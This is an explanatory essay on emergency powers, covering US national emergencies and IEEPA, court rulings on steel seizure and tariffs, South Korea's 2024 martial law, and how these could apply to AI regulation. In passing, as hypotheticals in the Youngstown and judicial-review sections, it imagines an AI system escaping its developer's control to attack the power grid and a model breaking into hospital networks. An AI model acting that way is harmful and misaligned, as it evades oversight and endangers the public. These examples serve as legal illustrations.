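Based on the status notes in the Brennan Center's list, 47 national emergencies were in force in late June 2026. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. Trump has since let the Hong Kong emergency lapse and declared a new one on the power grid, so the total is still 47 if he has renewed the rest. The Heritage Foundation counted 41 in June 2023.

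Other counts differ. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48 for early 2026, and The Fulcrum gives "more than 50". Counting is difficult partly because presidents sometimes neither end nor renew an emergency. The Brennan Center could not find a termination or renewal for either the 2009 swine flu emergency or a 1980 emergency concerning trade with Iran. Under the NEA, both should have expired on their first anniversary.

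Some emergencies have continued after the measures they supported ended. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi government funds but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. A 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but Trump continued it anyway.

Emergencies can also outlast the events that prompted them. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It was the 25th year in a row that the emergency had been renewed (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

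The yearly deadline does end an emergency when the president wants it to end. The Hong Kong emergency, declared in 2020, expired in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China welcomes U.S. decision not to extend Hong Kong-related national emergency* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the United States had made commitments on Hong Kong during trade talks in Madrid in 2025. By the ministry's account, Trump let the emergency lapse as part of a trade deal, and Congress played no part.

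Trump first declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power system in a May 2020 order. Biden suspended the order for 90 days in 2021, and nobody appears to have formally ended or renewed the emergency after that. Trump declared a new one in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). According to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026), the new order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk.

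### Export controls by emergency order

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the United States controlled exports of sensitive technology under emergency powers. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licenses for "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products with military uses, such as advanced computers and machine tools. Congress had given the Act an expiry date to force itself to review the system periodically, but it repeatedly let the date pass without agreeing on a new law.

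Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under IEEPA. Reagan did this in 1983 and 1984, and George H. W. Bush in 1990. Clinton issued two declarations in the summer of 1994, and the second remained in place until 2001. Congress revived the Act in late 2000, but only until August 2001, when George W. Bush declared the sixth of these emergencies. Export controls depended on emergency powers for about 23 of the 24 years between August 1994 and August 2018.

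IEEPA requires a threat from abroad. Bush's order identified one in foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology after the Act expired. The renewal notices are blunter. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) describes the threat as "related to the expiration of the Export Administration Act of 1979", which means the emergency was Congress's failure to renew a statute.

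Congress had earlier objected to presidents using emergency powers to extend lapsed export controls. When the export law lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under an emergency that Nixon had declared in 1971 over the balance of payments. The following year, House and Senate committees cited this as one of the abuses that made IEEPA necessary. Reagan was using IEEPA for the same purpose within six years of its passage.

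The presidents had a good argument for the emergency orders, because without them American companies could have shipped sensitive equipment abroad without a license while Congress argued. Few legislators wanted that, and they mostly disagreed about how strict the controls should be. The Senate passed a replacement law by 85 to 14 in September 2001, but the House never did. In 2007 Congress raised the maximum criminal penalties under IEEPA, including those for breaking the export rules, to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

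So Congress accepted the arrangement, and keeping the controls was probably better than letting them lapse. But the expiry date no longer pressed legislators to compromise. They normally do so because they fear what will happen without the expiring law, but here the controls continued either way. A sunset clause in one statute achieves little if the executive can continue the same policy under another.

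Congress finally passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. It is now the main legal basis for US export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, and it lets the Commerce Department change the rules without first asking for public comment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did so in November 2026 with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The executive therefore kept much of the speed it had under the emergency and no longer needed to renew its authority each year.

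The emergency continued even then because three sections of the old Act stayed in force. They cover sanctions against foreign companies that spread weapons technology or break export rules, and the government carries them out under IEEPA. Presidents have therefore kept renewing the 2001 declaration, most recently in August 2026 (House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2026). Congress could remove the need for these renewals by moving the three sections into ordinary law.

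### Are most renewals just routine sanctions?

Defenders of the system can argue that these numbers are less alarming than they look. All but a few of the emergencies in force rest on IEEPA, and most of those freeze the property of foreign officials, armed groups or criminals. Few Americans would object to freezing a warlord's bank account. Congress has often directed presidents to use IEEPA, and Casey and colleagues report that it did not try to end an IEEPA-based emergency until 2023. They also cite the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who argues that statutes like IEEPA have brought emergencies inside the constitutional order.

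The count is also high partly because of reform. Before 1977, a president could use one old emergency for many unrelated purposes. IEEPA requires a separate declaration for each new threat, so the number of emergencies has grown, but each now has a title, a date and a stated reason. Forty-seven specific emergencies may well be easier to oversee than the four that Church and Mathias found.

This reply is largely right about ordinary sanctions. "Emergency" has become a legal label for a standard foreign policy tool, and the main objection is that Congress should give the tool a more accurate name and vote on it occasionally.

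But Congress's silence is weak evidence that it approves of any particular emergency. Since 1985, ending one against the president's will has required two thirds of both chambers, so many members who oppose an emergency will not bother to try. In 2019, an emergency survived even though majorities in both chambers voted to end it.

The reply also fails for emergencies that presidents use at home. Diamond, who works for an environmental law group, counted orders and proclamations that contained the word "emergency" but did not rely on IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many as any other president this century issued in four or eight years. The count is crude because it includes some orders that don't rely on the NEA and misses emergency actions by agencies. The difference is still large, and no crisis that year was comparable to the pandemic.

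Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, citing insufficient energy production. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants from closing and to cut back environmental reviews, while the administration blocked wind projects. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Supporters could reasonably argue that the grid needs power that doesn't depend on the weather, but that debate about energy policy belongs in Congress.

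Presidents can use even a routine emergency to justify much larger actions. Biden used the Covid-19 emergency, which Trump had declared, to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt. Trump used IEEPA to impose worldwide tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorize them. The Heritage Foundation says Obama used the September 11 emergency to get around spending limits on a naval base in Bahrain.

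Presidents have already used emergencies of this kind to regulate AI. In 2015 Obama declared one over malicious hacking, mainly to freeze foreign hackers' assets. In October 2023 Biden used it in an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but renewed the hacking emergency in March 2026. Another emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023, restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Trump renewed it in a Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). A president who wanted to restrict foreign access to AI models or compute might therefore be able to expand an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one.

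## How US courts have reviewed emergency powers: steel in 1952, tariffs in 2026

Congress rarely ends an emergency against the president's wishes, so people who object to an emergency measure often go to court. Two of the most important rulings against a president came in 1952, over steel mills, and in 2026, over tariffs. In both, the Supreme Court ruled on whether the president had the legal power he claimed, without deciding whether the emergency was real.

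### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In late 1951, American steelworkers and their employers could not agree on a new contract. The country was fighting in Korea, and President Truman believed a strike would endanger the troops, since almost all weapons needed steel. Mediation failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

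Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge barred Sawyer from keeping the mills, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled against Truman on June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure.

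The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) by a vote of 6 to 3, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called the Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected allowing emergency seizures to stop strikes.

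The president's authority could then come only from the Constitution. The government argued that he had "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe, partly as commander in chief. Black replied that command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The strike went ahead after the ruling and lasted about seven weeks.

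### Justice Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now remember *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* mainly for Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he argued that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on what Congress has done.

A president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. Requiring a license to export advanced AI chips is an example, because the requirement rests on the Export Control Reform Act.

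When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. Suppose an AI system had escaped its developer's control and was attacking the power grid from a private data center. If no statute covered the situation, an order to disconnect the data center would fall into this zone, and many judges would probably be sympathetic to it.

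A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, for example by seizing a company's data center to train a government model after Congress voted down a bill to allow it. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set out several ways to handle such situations and Truman had chosen a different one.

The government cited President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941 as a precedent. Jackson had defended that seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general. He found the two cases decisively different, and added that a judge could not treat an advocate's press statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

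Jackson also suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain's wartime ministers also held enormous powers, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Such control seems necessary but not sufficient, since Hungary's parliament formally controlled the emergency but its majority always approved it.

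### What the Court decided about tariffs

On February 1, 2025, President Trump cited emergencies over illegal drugs and announced tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. On April 2 he declared another emergency, over trade deficits, and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner. A week later the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

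Only Congress can impose tariffs in peacetime, unless it delegates the power. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that Congress had delegated it through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that those two words do not cover tariffs.

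Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that "regulate" does not normally include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities, but the government conceded that the agency can't tax that trading. The government also could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

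Justice Elena Kagan counted the actions that the key provision of IEEPA allows. It has nine verbs, such as "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", which can apply to eleven kinds of transaction, such as "use", "transfer" and "importation". Of the 99 possible combinations, the dispute was over "regulate" and "importation", and none of the other 98 raises revenue.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they read a law as granting vast power. In 2023, for instance, the Court ruled that authority to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not cover President Biden's debt cancellation. The tariffs were much bigger, since the government expected them to cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's almost fifty years. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, because a statute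 can deal with major problems without granting every major power.

Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the opinion, so just three of the nine justices applied the doctrine to IEEPA, though it remains part of the law. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to show it. Kagan had objected to the doctrine in earlier cases, where she thought the Court had used it to cancel powers that Congress had granted.

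Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that Congress knew this when it passed IEEPA in 1977. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and an appeals court had upheld it under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. Kavanaugh also pointed out that the ruling oddly lets a president block all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. This is a good point about policy, but the majority answered that a ban raises no money, and that the Constitution's drafters took particular care to keep taxation with Congress.

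The justices did not decide whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were emergencies, or "unusual and extraordinary" threats as IEEPA requires. The government had argued that courts may not review a president's emergency declaration. Roberts mentioned this claim as one reason to be wary of the power the president wanted, but neither accepted nor rejected it.

### A year of tariffs and a slow refund

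The Court ruled 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs, about seven times as long as the steel case took. Three lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful by the end of August 2025. But they paused their rulings during the appeals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains, so the government kept collecting the tariffs. Monthly revenue from all import taxes peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025, according to Wiseman's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026). The government had also kept the steel mills in 1952 after losing in the district court. A president who loses in a lower court may therefore be able to keep an emergency measure running until the Supreme Court rules.

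The Supreme Court did not say what should happen to the roughly $166 billion in tariffs collected from more than 330,000 importers. In March 2026 Richard Eaton, the trade court judge in charge of the refund cases, ruled that everyone who had paid was entitled to a refund. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the government had returned more than $115 billion, or about 70 percent, by August. Thousands of importers were still waiting in November, many of them small businesses that had run into technical errors or could not afford a lawyer.

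The government wants to limit refunds to importers who sued. Its lawyers argued that Eaton overstepped his authority by ordering refunds for all importers, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). They told an appeals court that Supreme Court precedent bars such universal relief (Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*). On October 8, Eaton's court certified a class action that could cover all importers, and the government had until December 9 to respond to a request for automatic refunds. Shoppers who paid higher prices will get money back only if companies choose to pass it on.

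The tariffs soon returned under other laws. Angeles and Fritz (2026) recount that within hours of the ruling the White House ended the IEEPA tariffs and imposed new ones under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". The government had earlier told a court that the section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits, but Trump's proclamation cited trade deficits. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is uncertain how far courts would defer to the president on whether the section's conditions were met.

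Trump set the rate at 10 percent, and the 150 days ran out on July 24. By early June, the administration had proposed tariffs on sixty economies under Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices (Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026)). On the day the temporary tariffs expired, new ones of 10 and 12.5 percent took effect on most imports, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*.

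Kavanaugh had predicted this, writing that Trump had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". He was largely right about the outcome, but the choice of statute still matters because Section 301 requires officials to investigate, consult the country concerned and publish their findings. A president can't use it to raise a country's tariff rate from 84 to 125 percent overnight, as Trump did with China under IEEPA.

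### Could a president halt AI training under IEEPA?

Suppose a president declares an emergency over advanced AI and, citing IEEPA, forbids anyone in the United States to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. The order would apply to American companies using their own data centers. *Learning Resources* doesn't settle whether this would be lawful, but it helps show what the arguments would be.

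The president would first need a foreign threat. The risk that an American company will lose control of its own model is mostly domestic. The government could instead point to foreign spies who might steal the model weights, or to foreign hackers who might use the finished model. Those dangers are plausible, but they support an order to improve security or screen customers better than an order to stop all training. A judge might well ask whether the halt addressed the foreign threat or whether the government only cited that threat to gain legal authority.

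The order could also cover only property in which there is a foreign interest. IEEPA's phrase "any interest" is broad, so the government could cite foreign investors, lenders or cloud customers. But some training runs might involve only American money, American-owned chips and American users. Because IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions, halting all large runs would probably exceed the president's authority under it, even if the president could stop many of them.

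The government's best argument rests on the statute's verbs, which include "prohibit" and "use". Tariffs failed because no word in the statute covered raising revenue. An order forbidding a company to use its chips for training is much closer than a tariff to the other 98 actions Kagan counted. The three justices who relied on an ordinary reading of the statute might find such an order easier to accept, at least where there was a clear foreign interest. But the majority described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company training a model in Texas is not obviously either kind of actor.

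The difference between taxing and prohibiting also weakens an example from the Cato Institute. Cato imagines a future president using IEEPA to ban imports of gasoline cars for climate reasons, and suggests that a ruling for Trump would have left "no serious legal obstacle". But the Court's ruling against tariffs did not rule out import bans. Such a president would still have to show a foreign threat, but the word "prohibit" in IEEPA would support her ban.

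The scale of the power claimed would count against the government, because no president has used IEEPA to stop a whole domestic industry from doing its main work, and the companies could lose many billions of dollars. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would presumably ask for clear authorization, and IEEPA doesn't mention AI or computing. They might be less strict than they were about tariffs, though, because Roberts emphasized Congress's control of taxation and left open how he would treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

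A court might also consider what Congress has done about AI. The companies could argue that Congress has declined to order a pause, since it has not acted on Senator Sanders's bill. But that is weaker evidence than Congress's rejection of the seizure amendment in 1947, because the Sanders bill never got a vote.

The government would argue that courts should defer to the president when national security is at stake. Kavanaugh, who gives the fullest version of this argument, says that Congress deliberately writes foreign affairs laws in broad terms because it can't foresee what the president will face, and that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to such a law. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, although it found that IEEPA's text did not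 authorize this. The *Learning Resources* majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow", but it shows how far judges may go to avoid undoing the settlement of a crisis.

One good reply is that Truman's lawyers made the national security argument while American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and still lost. Another is that an order to halt training inside the United States is largely domestic policy, even if foreign rivals are one reason for it. The dissenters in the tariff case stressed that tariffs apply only to foreign goods, so those justices might not treat a training halt the same way.

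The Court would probably strike down a complete halt under IEEPA, but would be more likely to uphold a narrower order, such as a ban on training large models for customers in a hostile country. This is a guess, since no such case exists yet, and a recent disaster could change the justices' minds. A president could also look for another statute, as Trump did with tariffs. Export control orders, for example, are harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from much of the usual court review.

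Even an unlawful halt might achieve most of what the president wanted. If lower courts paused their rulings during the appeals, a six-month ban could expire before the Supreme Court ruled. Unlike a tariff, which the government can repay with interest, six months of lost research can't be given back to a company. A court that wrongly blocked the order could also cause irreversible harm, because the company might finish and release a dangerous model. Both sides would have a strong reason to want a ruling within weeks, as in 1952.

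### Should judges decide whether an emergency is real?

All of this assumes that a court would accept the president's claim that there was an emergency. Law professor Ilya Somin, who helped represent the small businesses that won the tariff case, argues that courts should examine the facts behind such a claim without deferring to the president.

He argues that Congress wrote conditions into these laws, and a condition does not limit anyone who can declare it satisfied. Judges decide disputed facts every day. The government should be able to prove a real emergency, and if it can't, that is a good reason to leave the matter to Congress. The American trade deficit, which has lasted for decades, would clearly fail this test.

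The usual reply is that judges are badly placed to do this. They see less intelligence than the president and know less about foreign governments, and voters can't remove them if they get it wrong. Roberts himself wrote that the Court had "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". In a true emergency, blocking a needed measure may also lead to deaths, a greater harm than the money an unnecessary measure may cost.

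This reply is much stronger for an attack in progress than for a trade deficit, and an AI emergency could be of either kind. If a model were breaking into hospital networks, few judges would want to hold hearings before letting officials act. If the president instead feared what models might be able to do in two years, there would be time to present evidence. Some of it would be secret, but judges can review classified documents in private. Much of it would be test results from AI companies, which might know more about the danger than the president or the court.

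Courts could also defer to the president on whether a threat exists but check whether the measure addresses it. The Court of International Trade did this in 2025, when it ruled against the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking partly because taxing ordinary imports did not "deal with" the trafficking. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so it is unclear how much authority this approach has. In an AI case, a judge could accept that foreign spies were trying to steal model weights and still question whether stopping every American company from training would address that threat.

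## South Korea's martial law of December 2024

South Korea's parliament ended an emergency within hours, long before any court could have heard a case. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. About two and a half hours later, the National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end it, and Yoon agreed to lift it at around 4:30 a.m.

Yoon's declaration of martial law was South Korea's first since 1980 (Umeda, *FALQs*, Library of Congress, 2024). Yoon was a conservative, and the liberal Democratic Party held 170 of the National Assembly's 300 seats (Asia News Network, *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo*, 2025). The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials during his term and was cutting his budget. Yoon accused the opposition of "anti-state activities plotting rebellion". But the constitutional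 law blog I-CONnect pointed out that the country was not at war or facing unrest, and that the government and courts were working normally.

### What the decree banned and what the troops did

The decree, *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo*, took effect at 11 p.m. It prohibited all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, local assemblies and parties. It also put all media under military control and banned strikes, protests and "fake news". One article gave junior doctors, who had walked out months earlier in a separate dispute over health policy, 48 hours to return to work or face punishment under martial law.

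The police blockaded the Assembly. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. The Constitutional Court's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025) found that Yoon told the army's special warfare commander that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum and that soldiers should break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". The defense minister had military counterintelligence look for 14 people, including the Speaker and party leaders, to arrest them if necessary. Other troops went to the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. Yoon said he suspected election fraud.

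### A majority vote with no veto

Article 77 of the constitution lets the president proclaim martial law in "war, armed conflict or similar national emergency". He has to discuss it with the cabinet first and notify the Assembly without delay, but he doesn't need anyone's consent. The main check comes afterwards, when a majority of all Assembly members can ask him to lift martial law and he "shall comply". The Assembly is a single chamber of 300, so this takes 151 votes. The members don't have to prove that the emergency is false, and the president can't veto their request, whereas an American president can veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency.

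Article 77 also lists what martial law may override. In the text that the Asia Pacific Forum reproduces, the list covers warrants, freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association, and the powers of the executive and the judiciary, but not the legislature. So the decree's ban on National Assembly activity had no basis in the article, and it targeted the one body that could end the emergency that night.

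The rule's weakness is that the Assembly's vote does not end martial law by itself. According to the newspaper Asia Business Daily, the Supreme Court held in 1955 that martial law continues until the president lifts it, even after the Assembly has demanded this. The newspaper's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* reports that the president must also put the lifting through a cabinet meeting. Yoon was legally required to end martial law but did not do so for about three and a half hours that night.

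### The night of the vote

The Democratic Party called its members to the Assembly as soon as Yoon had spoken. Because of the police blockade, some climbed over the wall and others never got in. Citizens gathered outside and confronted the troops.

IACL-AIDC Blog's *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (2024) reports that soldiers broke a second-floor window and entered the Assembly building at 12:34 a.m., and that Speaker Woo Won-shik took the chair a minute later. He opened the session at 12:47, put the resolution to a vote at 1:00, and had the result at 1:02. Woo followed the normal procedure even with soldiers in the building, which was probably wise, since a flawed vote would have given Yoon an excuse to ignore it. Elsewhere in the building, staff were physically holding the soldiers back. Security officer Park You-soo held on to two of them as they pushed past, according to the interview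 in Park Ung's *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026).

Woo notified Yoon and the defense ministry of the result, got no reply, and asked again at 4 a.m. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's People Power Party, had also publicly asked Yoon to comply (Asia Business Daily's *President, Please Proclaim the Lift of Martial Law According to the Constitution*). Yoon lifted martial law about half an hour after Woo's second request.

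### How much depended on luck

Under Article 77, a vote was enough to end martial law, but the article did not guarantee that the vote could take place. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick result to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Soldiers were inside the National Assembly building for 28 minutes before the resolution passed, and it would not have passed if they had cleared the chamber as Yoon wanted.

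Live broadcasting probably helped too. Television stations and lawmakers with phones kept showing the scene despite the decree, so people knew where to go. Any soldier who dragged out an elected member would have done it in front of the whole country, though nobody can say how much being on camera mattered to the soldiers.

The opposition's majority was also a matter of circumstance. If Yoon's party had held the 170 seats, the same rule would have required at least 21 of its members to vote against their own president. Han's appeal suggests that some would have. But four days later most of the party boycotted the first attempt to impeach Yoon, and the motion failed, as Michigan Public's *South Korean President Yoon's impeachment vote fails after ruling party boycotts it* (2024) reports. Removing a president is a much bigger step than ending martial law, so the boycott is only a rough guide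 to how they would have voted that night.

A president with a majority would also have had little reason to send troops to the Assembly. He would more likely have used emergency powers against another target, such as a newspaper or a company, and his party might well have let him, as Orbán's party did in Hungary.

If the troops had sealed the chamber, the rule would have been useless until members could meet somewhere else. Article 77 sets no time limit, so martial law would have continued for as long as Yoon wanted. Impeachment would not have helped, because it also requires an Assembly vote, and the Constitutional Court can remove a president only after the Assembly impeaches him.

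### Removal and the criminal trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, on its second attempt, by 204 votes to 85. The impeachment suspended him from office, and on April 4, 2025, all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him.

The impeachment decision came 111 days after the case began, according to *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025). The justices rejected Yoon's arguments that martial law was a political question courts could not review and that it had been too short to do any harm. They also decided whether there had been an emergency at all, a question the US Supreme Court left open in the tariff case. Hong, a South Korean judge, quotes their test, under which martial law requires "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone". Neither a president's own sense of crisis nor the expectation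 of a future one is enough.

The Constitutional Court accepted that the opposition had brought an unusual number of impeachments against officials in Yoon's government and should have compromised more. But it found that Yoon could have responded with vetoes and court cases, and that most of what he objected to had not yet taken effect. It also found that he had told some cabinet members of his plan without any real discussion.

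The first stage of the most serious criminal case ended on February 19, 2026, when the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, since that might deter a future president from using the army against an imminent threat. They ruled that Yoon's declaration became insurrection because he sent armed forces to stop the Assembly from working. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because a president who only misjudges a threat may still lose office, while prison is a possible penalty for using force against the body that can overrule him.

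Yoon appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

A second case against Yoon became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation to hide the violation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

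In the third case, prosecutors accused Yoon of secretly sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024, two months before martial law, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for the declaration. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years, and the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to 23 years on December 4, 2026, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports.

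### Changes to the martial law rules

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act. Soldiers and police now need the Speaker's approval to enter the Assembly, and nobody may obstruct its members, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Attempts to Trample the National Assembly with Military Boots* (2025) adds that detained lawmakers may attend a session on lifting martial law, and that the government must send the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting whenever it declares martial law.

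Obstructing the Assembly was already unconstitutional when soldiers came to the building in 2024. The amendment may still help, because an officer who wants to refuse an order to obstruct the Assembly can now cite a specific ban.

A proposed constitutional amendment would have gone much further. Under the draft that Kim and Shim (2026) describe, martial law would lapse if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. According to Asia Business Daily, a vote to lift it would also take effect at once, which would close the gap left by the 1955 ruling. Keeping lawmakers out of the Assembly, which would have prolonged martial law in 2024, would have ended it within two days under the draft. The 48-hour rule would offer less protection if the majority were loyal to the president, although its members would at least have to vote for martial law in public.

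The amendment failed on May 7, 2026, when a People Power Party boycott left only 178 members present, too few to provide the 191 votes needed (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). The party said it did not oppose constitutional revision as such, but objected that the government was rushing through a piecemeal package so that the referendum would coincide with the June local elections (The Korea Times, 2026, *Constitutional revision drive stalls as PPP boycotts Assembly vote*).

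President Lee Jae Myung, who was elected to replace Yoon, again promised constitutional safeguards on the second anniversary of martial law (Ji, 2026, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*). The Assembly's current Speaker wants an amendment by 2027 that would let future presidents serve two four-year terms (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Assembly to lead constitutional amendment; Speaker rules out Lee's reelection*). The People Power Party has vowed to resist any revision during Lee's term, which lasts until 2030 (Son, 2026, *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*). It holds 106 or 107 of 286 seats, enough to block an amendment.

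### When the public cannot see the threat

Yoon's claim was easy to check because anyone in Seoul could see that there was no war. Lawmakers didn't need a briefing before they voted, and soldiers had good reason to doubt their orders.

Suppose a president announced instead that a secret test had shown an AI model could disable the power grid, and sent officials to take over three data centers. Legislators could not verify the claim within a few hours. Citizens would not know whether to protest or support the takeover, and there might be little to film, since a few engineers could carry out the order behind a locked gate. Those engineers might comply slowly, as some soldiers did in Seoul, but they would probably be less sure that they were right to do so.

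A majority could still legally end the emergency without proving anything about the model. But members who can't judge the danger may be afraid to vote against the president, or may mistakenly end an order that was protecting people. Requiring approval within 48 hours would help, since a government that needs votes has a reason to show legislators its evidence, in a closed session if necessary.

The drone case is a reason for legislators not to rely on the executive's evidence alone. Prosecutors did not charge Yoon over the flights until November 2025, eleven months after martial law. A president who wanted control of an AI company would need to do much less, because he could release the most alarming test result and keep the others classified. Legislators would need to hear from the company and from outside experts with access to the model.

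The Constitutional Court's test of an actual crisis would also suit AI poorly, though it is a good rule for deciding when to put soldiers on the streets. Officials may be able to stop some AI dangers only in advance, for example before a thief copies a model's weights. Under such a test, a government that wanted to act that early would need powers that parliament had already granted in ordinary law.

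## Emergency control of communications and information

South Korea's martial law decree put all media under military control, though broadcasters kept filming. A US president could close radio stations and telephone networks without martial law, under a provision that Congress wrote in 1934 and expanded during the Second World War. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet the provision covers.

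### What Section 706 allows

Section 706 of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *War powers of President* (2010), governs emergency control of communications and has separate rules for radio and wire.

The president can use the radio power after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality. He may then suspend the rules for radio stations for as long as he sees fit, close any station and remove its equipment, or let a government department run it.

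The trigger for emergency powers over wire communications is narrower, since the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A flood or an epidemic would not be enough. The powers are much the same, but they end six months after the war or threat is over, or earlier if Congress passes a concurrent resolution. *INS v. Chadha* made such resolutions unusable against a president in 1983, so Congress probably can no longer end the powers early this way.

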